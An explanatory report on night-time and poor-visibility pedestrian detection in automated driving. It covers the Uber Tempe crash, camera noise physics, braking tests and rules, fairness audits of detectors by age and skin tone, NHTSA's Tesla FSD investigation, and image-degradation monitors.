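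Based on the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 kilometres an hour. If deceleration had been allowed to build up at 20 metres per second cubed, the faster rate Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 kilometres an hour. Removing the pause alone would have helped little. The car needed a correct prediction much earlier to stop in time.

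Volvo had fitted the car with emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it supports keeping a second braking system but does not show how well that system worked in the dark.

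The operator was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators, among other factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017 and rarely checked the videos of its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

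### What the cameras recorded

Herzberg becomes visible in the video from the car's forward camera only about 2 seconds before the impact, at roughly 38 metres. Her white shoes appear first, then the bicycle's wheel rims. Radar and LiDAR had detected her at nearly three times that distance.

People could see further than the video suggests. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the site could see a colleague in similar dark clothes, also holding a bicycle, from 194 metres away. The officer expected to see someone, so this distance is an upper limit for an ordinary driver. Still, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

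Darkness may have contributed indirectly. Cameras provide much of the detail that distinguishes a person from a vehicle, but in the NTSB's timeline every label came from radar or LiDAR. Better camera images might have made the labels more consistent. But after the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, which did not require better images. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber's engineers already knew how this crash had happened, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

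### What darkness does to a camera image

A camera pixel counts photons, the particles of light, during the exposure. They arrive at random, so a pixel that collects *N* photons on average varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. This variation is called shot noise. For two neighbouring pixels, one on a pedestrian's coat and one on the road behind, the difference relative to the noise is

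$$\frac{|N_1-N_2|}{\sqrt{N_1+N_2}}$$

If the camera collects 10,000 photons from the road by day and 8,000 from the coat, the difference is about 15 times the noise, and the edge of the coat is obvious. At night, with a hundredth of the light, the counts fall to 100 and 80 and the difference is only 1.5 times the noise, although the coat is still 20 per cent darker than the road. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the noise as much as the difference. The sensor's electronics also add noise, which matters most when there are few photons.

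A network can recover some of this by combining pixels, because pooling *n* of them raises the ratio by a factor of √*n*. In KITTI's camera images, an adult 38 metres away covers about 290 pixels, so pooling them could in principle raise the ratio from 1.5 to about 25. But at twice the distance, headlamps deliver a quarter of the light and the person covers a quarter of the pixels, so the ratio drops from 25 to about 6.

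A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves in the image. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a pedestrian crossing the road 38 metres away moves by less than one pixel. If the car is turning at 20 degrees a second, the whole image shifts by about 8 pixels, nearly the width of that pedestrian. Long exposures at night therefore cause more blur at a junction than on a straight road.

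NHTSA describes headlamp design as a trade-off between seeing far ahead and avoiding dazzling other drivers. This limits how bright headlamps can be and is why cars have a lower and an upper beam. The lower beam points downwards, so it tends to light a distant pedestrian's legs before the rest of the body.

Oncoming headlamps saturate the pixels they fall on directly, and some of their light scatters in the windscreen and lens and spreads over the rest of the image. If scattered light adds 900 photons to both pixels in the night example, the difference between coat and road is still 20 photons, but the noise more than triples and the ratio of difference to noise falls from 1.5 to 0.45.

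### Stopping within the visible distance

A car can stop for a pedestrian only if it detects them from further away than its stopping distance:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

*v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *a* is the deceleration. The table assumes a half-second delay and compares Uber's testing speed in Tempe with the 25 mph limit the company set itself when it resumed testing.

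| Speed | Distance before braking | Total, dry road (7 m/s²) | Total, wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 6 m | 15 m | 21 m |
| 72 km/h (45 mph) | 10 m | 39 m | 61 m |

How far away a car's headlamps reveal a pedestrian depends on the beam and the pedestrian's clothing. Herzberg appeared on video at 38 metres, which is a usable figure for one camera and one dark coat, with some light from street lamps. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car relying on that camera would stop with more than 15 metres to spare, even on a wet road. At 72, it would narrowly fail to stop in time on a dry road, and on a wet one it would hit the pedestrian at about 48 kilometres an hour. These figures assume that the detector recognises the person in the first image that shows them, but a noisy image can delay detection. At 72 kilometres an hour, each half-second of delay adds 10 metres to the stopping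 distance.

### Production cars in night tests

Many new cars have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, which brakes when the driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that it reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). This limitation matters because most fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night.

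Clothing that makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see does not necessarily help automatic emergency braking avoid them. Kidd and Spivey (2025) varied the road lighting and a dummy's clothes in an IIHS study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. The cars were a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester (Autobody News, *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*). The dummy wore white, black, black with reflective strips, or black trousers with a highly reflective jacket. The CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 per cent, while the Forester avoided it in all but one run.

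Reflective material sends headlamp light back towards the car. In a camera image, it can appear as a few glaring patches that hide the outline of the body, and a detector trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may not recognise the result as a person. This explanation is plausible, but the crash counts cannot confirm it. Three cars are too few to represent the market, but the Forester's result shows that 2023 technology could avoid these failures. The failures most endanger road workers and police officers, who wear reflective clothing because they stand in traffic at night.

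In night tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, cars with pedestrian braking avoided no impacts in 2019 and 60 per cent in 2025, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports. High-visibility clothing again had mixed effects, improving avoidance in some cases and preventing detection entirely in others. A track test cannot support AASHTO Journal's conclusion that the technology is significantly reducing night-time crashes. The newer cars may well do better on dark roads than those in the IIHS crash data, but confirming this requires their crash records.

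In 2021, AAA tested simulated rain separately by spraying water onto the windscreen. The target was a stationary car rather than a pedestrian, and the test cars hit it in 17 per cent of runs at 25 mph and 33 per cent at 35 mph. The spray blurs the view through the glass but doesn't reproduce a wet road or rain between the car and the target, so real rain could be worse. Neither set of tests covers a pedestrian in rain at night.

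### The US rule on braking in the dark

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, would make night performance a legal requirement for nearly all new cars and light trucks. As Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must detect pedestrians in both darkness and daylight and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. They must also brake for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and avoid contact with it at up to 62 mph. The pedestrian tests in darkness use both the lower and the upper beam, so a car cannot pass with the upper beam alone. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

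Carmakers object that the requirements will cost too much and frustrate drivers. Their trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the next month while the government reviews it.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large manufacturers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and giving small manufacturers until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal after public comment, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final.

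NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. It concludes that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". AAA's results are consistent with this, because a car that avoids 60 per cent of impacts is much better than one that avoids none but still falls well short of a standard that requires avoidance. The agency is also asking for evidence on false braking, the concern that led Uber to program its one-second pause. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that Perez (2026) quotes in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

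### Tesla's robotaxis and the grey kitten

A driverless service can also respond to poor night vision by limiting its hours. On 3 October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He wrote that the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets that are hard to see, "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Potter quotes the post in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

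The photon arithmetic shows why a kitten is much harder to detect than an adult. Suppose the kitten is 15 centimetres tall and 25 long, with fur only 10 per cent darker than the road. At 38 metres, it covers about 13 pixels in KITTI's camera. Under the same night lighting, its difference from the road, pooled over those pixels, is less than 3 times the noise, compared with about 25 times for the adult in the dark coat. Tesla's cameras differ from KITTI's, but the comparison between the two targets would be similar.

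Musk also suggested that AI analysis of photon counts would let ordinary cameras see well in the dark, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026). Using the sensor's raw counts can preserve faint differences that normal image processing removes, but it cannot reduce the randomness of photon arrival.

Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that LiDAR and radar would solve the problem, and notes that Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021. LiDAR supplies its own light, which helps it detect grey fur on a grey road, but it does not guarantee that a car will avoid a collision. 凤凰网 also reports that a Waymo car equipped with LiDAR killed a cat late one night in 2025, and in Tempe a LiDAR detected an adult for five seconds without preventing the crash.

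A closing time is also a crude way to limit driving in the dark. The sun sets in Austin at about a quarter past seven in early October, so a service that runs until 11 p.m. spends nearly four hours a night in the dark. Closing at that hour reduces the time driven in the dark but does not make the cars safer during the dark hours that remain. A limit based on measured light, or a lower speed on unlit roads, would address the hazard more directly.

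## Pedestrian detection across skin tone and age

A fairness audit of a pedestrian detector compares how well it finds people from different groups. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared lighter-skinned with darker-skinned pedestrians. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison and also compared children with adults and female with male pedestrians. There is strong evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults, but the evidence that they do worse on darker-skinned pedestrians is much weaker than early headlines suggested.

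### Skin tone in BDD100K

BDD100K has no skin-tone labels, so Wilson and colleagues added them. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns, and grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. Three online workers labelled each person in the training images, and a label counted if at least two of them agreed. The researchers labelled the validation images themselves. In a trial on small crops, even the same annotator gave different answers on different occasions, so the researchers kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels.

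Such a box might be 65 pixels wide and 155 high. An adult would appear that tall in KITTI's camera from less than 8 metres away, but a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour needs about 15 metres to stop. The audit therefore provides little evidence about detecting people at the distances where a car has to start braking.

Wilson and colleagues tested eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN trained on COCO. The table gives the models' average scores, with the lighter-skinned group first.

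| Test images | People | AP | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 387 / 100 | 59.2 / 54.6 | 92.0 / 91.4 | 67.1 / 55.9 |
| Validation, without occluded people | | 63.5 / 58.7 | 94.9 / 94.8 | 74.6 / 62.1 |
| Training | 2,724 / 789 | 56.2 / 57.6 | 90.7 / 93.2 | 62.0 / 62.2 |
| Training, without occluded people | 1,855 / 570 | 60.6 / 59.6 | 94.6 / 95.1 | 68.6 / 65.1 |

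On the validation images, the gap is 11.2 points at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75 but only 0.6 at 0.5. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. For a box 65 pixels wide, a sideways error of 10 pixels is enough to miss the stricter threshold. At 8 metres, that error is about 11 centimetres, which is unlikely to decide whether a car brakes.

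The gap on the validation set may also be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the AP for 100 people could be off by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The COCO detectors had never seen the training images, so these can serve as a larger test set, and on them the gap disappears. It partly returns when occluded people are excluded. Wilson and colleagues report these results in the appendix, where they concede that the original gap may be a sampling error. The results contradict their claim in the main text that the gap persists on the training set.

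Darkness does not explain the gap that Wilson and colleagues found between skin tones. Across all validation images, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K scored 2.8 points lower for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. By day, the gap was similar, with scores of 54.6 for darker-skinned and 57.2 for lighter-skinned people. At night, the detector scored higher for darker-skinned people, at 50.8 compared with 43.3, but this is weak evidence because only 15 darker-skinned people appeared at night. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a later audit by Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), cites Wilson and colleagues for 2.8 per cent lower precision on darker skin in low light, although the 2.8-point gap in the original paper covers all validation images.

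Wilson and colleagues then tried to shrink the gap by changing the training loss:

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the detector's loss on example *i*, and $w_i$ is α for a darker-skinned person and 1 for everything else. With α = 1, lighter-skinned people have about 3.5 times as much influence on training because there are 3.5 times as many of them. With α = 3, the 789 darker-skinned people count as much as 2,367 would. This raised AP from 51.8 to 53.9 for darker-skinned people and from 54.6 to 55.8 for lighter-skinned people. However, the gap shrank by only 0.9 points, and the test used the same 100 people.

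### Eight detectors, by age, sex and skin tone

Li and colleagues used 8,311 images from BDD100K, EuroCity Persons and CityPersons, which adds pedestrian labels to Cityscapes. Two annotators independently judged the age and sex of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The sample contains 19,524 adults but only 591 children. The skin-tone labels are those that Wilson and colleagues had collected for the BDD100K training images.

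The table shows each detector's miss rate, which is the percentage of labelled people for whom it returned no box with an IoU above 0.5. The first four detectors find many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Male | Female | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
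| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 32.9 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 35.3 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 29.8 | 31.0 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 23.8 | 43.9 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

To check whether a gap could be chance, Li and colleagues used the two-proportion z-test:

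$$z = \frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the miss rates of two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, and *p* is the miss rate of both groups together. RetinaNet missed 8.33 per cent of 2,724 lighter-skinned people and 4.44 per cent of 789 darker-skinned ones, which gives a *z* of about 3.7. Anything above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

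All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) reported a similar result for older detection methods. The average difference between female and male pedestrians was small and not significant. For skin tone, three general detectors missed significantly more lighter-skinned people, while three of the specialised ones missed slightly more darker-skinned people. Because these differences run in opposite directions, the average gap was only 0.4 points. The skin-tone result also matches what Wilson and colleagues found on the training images, because the skin-tone labels are the same.

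The z-test treats every pedestrian as independent, but people walking together share the same light and often hide one another. The test therefore overstates how certain the gaps are, which matters more for the small gaps than for the 20-point gap for children.

### Percentage points and missed pedestrians

Li and colleagues write that the share of undetected adults is "20.14% lower" than that of children, meaning 20.14 percentage points lower. Out of 1,000 adults and 1,000 children, the average detector would miss about 238 adults and 439 children, a difference of 201. In relative terms, the same result means that it misses children 85 per cent more often than adults and detects 26 per cent fewer children than adults (561 against 762).

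A detector with a smaller gap in miss rate between adults and children can still miss more children. Cascade R-CNN misses 51 of every thousand adults and 266 of every thousand children, about five times the adult rate. MGAN misses 336 adults and 465 children per thousand. Its gap is smaller in both percentage points and relative terms, but it misses about 200 more children per thousand than Cascade R-CNN. Comparing detectors therefore requires each group's miss rate as well as the gap.

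### What changed between versions

Li and colleagues released the first version of their paper in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems*, a 2023 entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, treated that version's results for children and dark-skinned people as a credible risk of harm. The revised paper, published in a journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, keeps the result for children but no longer finds an overall disadvantage for darker skin, so the original title no longer reflects the paper's findings.

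Two further conclusions changed during revision. An intermediate version reported that low contrast made detection less fair to children and female pedestrians, but in the final version the gaps are largest at medium contrast. The reported effect of rain changed from slightly increasing the gaps to slightly reducing them, although the miss rates in the two versions are identical.

### Darkness, contrast and rain

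The table gives average miss rates for the eight detectors in each condition.

| Condition | Adults | Children | Male | Female | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 27.2 |
| Night | 37.7 | 63.2 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 47.2 | 44.0 |
| High contrast | 23.5 | 41.6 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Medium contrast | 23.1 | 44.2 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 30.4 | 29.6 |
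| Low contrast | 26.0 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 44.8 | 44.0 |
| No rain | 17.9 | 39.2 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
| Rain | 29.1 | 50.6 | 27.9 | 25.7 | 45.7 | 44.9 |

At night, the gap in miss rate between children and adults widens from 22.5 to 25.5 points, but the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.7 because the detectors also miss many more adults. The night images contain only about 70 children, so the sampling error is around 6 points and the 3-point increase may be due to chance. The absolute miss rate for children matters more here, since these detectors miss nearly two thirds of them at night.

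The detection gap between female and male pedestrians grows from almost zero by day to 3.4 points at night, and is significant for six of the eight detectors. Li and colleagues did not test whether height, clothing or something else causes it. The night-time gap for skin tone is 3.2 points, with lighter-skinned people missed more often.

The evidence on rain is weak. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests a sample of only about 20 children. With so few children, even a gap of 20 percentage points can be statistically insignificant. This could explain why three specialised detectors no longer show a significant age gap in rain, which the final version presents as a possible reduction in bias.

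Li and colleagues had too few images of fog and snow to test either. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, simulated fog in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested the DETR detector. The largest difference in recall between pedestrians of different body sizes fell from 9.5 points in clear air to 5.0 in the thickest fog. The gap shrank because the fog hid adults as well, which does not benefit children.

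### Why detectors miss children

Children cover fewer pixels in an image than adults at the same distance. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, and in the CARLA tests the disadvantage of small bodies disappeared close to the car. Both results support size as a cause of missed detections among children, but neither study compared children with adults who appeared equally tall in the image, so they don't show whether size is the whole explanation.

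Training data could also contribute to the gap between children and adults. Children make up only 3 per cent of the people whose age Li and colleagues labelled, and training sets collected in similar ways probably contain few children too. When Li and colleagues cut the number of adults in their test set to a fifth, the gap stayed nearly the same, so the imbalance in the test set did not cause it. Testing the effect of training data would require retraining a detector with more images of children.

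Low contrast between a person and the background is a plausible cause of the gaps, but these audits did not measure it. Li and colleagues calculated contrast over the whole image, so a dark street with bright lamps can have high contrast even if a pedestrian in dark clothes is barely distinguishable from the road. They suggest brightening images or increasing their contrast to reduce the gaps, but they compared different scenes, not the same images before and after such a change. Brightening would also amplify noise.

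Labelling errors are hardest to rule out in the dark, where shadow can make skin look darker and a distant teenager can look like an adult. The two annotators agreed about as well on night images as on day images, but they could have made the same mistakes. The comparison also excludes people who appear too dark or too small to classify, who are probably the ones detectors miss most.

The skin-tone results of Pathiraja and colleagues depended on which images they used. On FACET, a collection of photographs with detailed labels for people, DETR detected lighter-skinned people more reliably. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR detected darker-skinned people more reliably.

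Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture instead, testing eight detectors, including the recent YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians from European cities. On average, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. These gaps remained among people who appeared large in the image, so size does not explain them. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 5 points for hiding a part of the head. A parked car hides more of a child than of an adult, so this effect may add to children's disadvantage, though the study did not record age.

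Their results also show that further training can narrow one gap while widening another. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, training YOLOv12-S on pedestrian images reduced the gap for straight elbows, which had been similar to that of the other general detectors, to 3.2 points. But it widened the gap between side and back views from 3.7 to 7.9 points, which matters for driving because people seen from the side are often crossing the road.

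### Wheelchair users, cyclists and other sensors

Most driving datasets label wheelchair users as pedestrians, so an audit cannot calculate a separate miss rate for them. *PMMA* (2026) provides nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids such as wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and uses them to test seven detectors. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) points out that an older collection of more than 17,000 images comes from hospitals and other indoor settings. A good score on that collection is therefore poor evidence of how well a detector works on a dark street. The audits by Wilson and Li cover only pedestrians, not cyclists.

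LiDAR does not depend on skin colour in the way a camera image does, but it has trouble telling similar shapes apart. In examples from *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), a LiDAR detector confused children with adults and adults with pushchairs, and a camera detector corrected the labels. Correct labels can help a car predict how people will move, as the Tempe crash showed. The examples do not show whether a car with LiDAR misses fewer children.

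Thermal cameras record body heat, so they do not need street lighting. Children can still be hard to detect, and *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal detector for young pedestrians, lists small size and lower thermal contrast among the remaining difficulties. *Equitable non-contact infrared thermography after solar loading using deep learning* (2023) found that sunlight distorts infrared temperature readings by an amount that depends on skin tone. That experiment measured temperature, not detection, so it gives a reason to test thermal detectors across skin tones but does not show that their accuracy differs. The claim that either sensor makes detection fairer is still theoretical.

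### From research detectors to cars on the road

All these audits tested research detectors on single images, while production systems use video and often several sensors, so the 20-point gap cannot be applied directly to a car on the road. But a person's size still matters with video. Suppose a detector can only find people who are at least 25 pixels tall. With KITTI's camera, it would detect a 1.7-metre adult from up to 47 metres away and a 1.1-metre child from up to 30. A car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour needs about 39 metres to stop on a dry road, so it could stop for the adult but would hit the child.

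The night braking tests show that a pedestrian's appearance can affect whether a production car stops, but they varied clothing rather than age or skin tone. Manufacturers could settle the question by publishing the distances at which their complete systems detect adults and children, by day and at night.

A car that detects all pedestrians equally well could still yield to some more readily than others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) finds that language models making driving decisions can reproduce human drivers' biases about whom to let cross.

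## The US investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras. Despite its name, it is a level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it at all times. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes that happened while FSD was driving in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The agency's main concern is that the software does not detect when visibility has become too poor for the cameras, and so does not warn the driver in time.

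### From four crashes to 3.2 million vehicles

US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. Four of these reports described Teslas that crashed after entering an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024).

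NHTSA first defined the alleged defect broadly, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions". That wording would cover a car that warned its driver promptly but then drove badly in the fog.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and narrowed the allegation. It now alleges that in reduced visibility, FSD's degradation detection system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The alleged defect would not include a failure to detect objects through fog if the system warned the driver in time.

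NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened the new phase. It covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The number of vehicles rose because the analysis includes newer model years.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The agency found additional crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

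Tesla introduced its degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. It probably would not have changed the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

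Nine is probably also an undercount. In its closing summary of the preliminary evaluation (same title, 2026), NHTSA reports that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying relevant crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

The investigation does not cover every condition that degrades a camera. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlamps may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. Night was the hardest condition for segmentation networks on ACDC, so a good outcome for Tesla would not show that FSD's perception works well in the dark.

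### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, the agency asks for the maximum distance at which the system can detect an object, and the maximum at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where Tesla has the data, it must also state how thick the fog was. These distances would be more useful for a safety decision than an average precision score because engineers can compare them directly with a car's stopping distance.

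NHTSA also asks how long each step of a warning takes:

1. from the moment fog or glare comes into view until the system recognises it,
2. from recognition until the system decides whether to keep driving,
3. from first detection until it alerts the driver,
4. from the alert until it switches itself off.

Tesla must also list any conditions that the system cannot recognise at all.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern an update that Tesla calls "direct photon count". In April 2025, Tesla said the update eliminated the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA wants a technical description, the test results, a list of the cars that have the update, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. Using the sensor's raw counts cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel or light that fog has scattered away.

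NHTSA also requests emails, meeting notes and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla gave the agency during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of driving with cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects what cameras miss. The contents are not public, and the title does not show whether the document reports test results or one engineer's opinion.

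The remaining requests mostly concern drivers. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to take over when they can't see ahead.

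### Tesla's response and the present status

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. The answers on detection distances and warning delays were still due in August.

The case appears to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which here would mean by September 2027. It can then close the case or press for a recall.

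The public may never see most of Tesla's evidence. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret "in perpetuity". It argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own cars and that others could use it to smear the company. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. In two more filings titled *Request for Confidential Treatment*, Tesla asked for the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents (December 2025) and on 8 more (March 2026, nine days before the upgrade).

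Redaction is a wider problem in federal crash records. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, in connection with three other deaths in crashes where Tesla reported that FSD or its older system, Autopilot, was engaged.

### How a car can tell that it sees badly

The simplest way to detect a degraded image is to measure statistics such as its contrast, sharpness or share of saturated pixels. These checks take little compute, but they can mistake an empty road under a grey sky for a degraded image, because that scene also has little contrast or detail.

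A second approach uses the detector's own uncertainty, but on corrupted COCO images this was a poor guide, especially when the corruption was mild.

A car can also check its cameras against an independent source, such as a map or radar. If a map shows a road sign 80 metres ahead and the camera does not detect it until it is 30 metres away, the camera's useful range has probably shrunk. If radar is tracking a vehicle 90 metres ahead that the camera has not detected, one of the two sensors is wrong. A single mismatch proves little, because maps go out of date and passing lorries hide signs, but a series of them is good evidence of a problem. This check measures how far away the car can detect things, which matters most.

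The fourth approach trains a network to recognise poor images. Becker and colleagues do this with a degradation manifold, an arrangement of images by how they are degraded rather than by what they show. Their program applies the same chain of corruptions, such as blur followed by noise, to two different photographs, and a small network attached to the detector learns to give them similar codes. It learns to give photographs with different corruptions different codes. An image's score is then its distance from the average code of clean images:

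$$S = 1 - z \cdot \mu$$

Here *z* is the code of the new image and μ is that of the average clean image, both scaled to length 1. *S* is 0 if they point in the same direction and 0.5 if the angle between them is 60 degrees. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a chosen threshold, and adds less than a millisecond of computing per image.

The table compares several signals on COCO images with mixed corruptions. It uses the same measure as the earlier comparison with detector confidence, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

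| Signal | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the image | 55% | 60% |
| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score | 75% | 83% |
| ARNIQA, learned image-quality features | 74% | 86% |
| Features of an ordinary detector | 64% | 80% |
| Classifier trained on clean and corrupted images | 85% | 90% |
| Degradation manifold | 89% | 97% |

The manifold performs best of these, but at severity 1 a plain classifier that uses the same detector features and training corruptions comes close. Most of the gain over an ordinary detector's features at that severity therefore comes from training on corrupted images, not from the manifold. The manifold's advantage is larger at severity 5.

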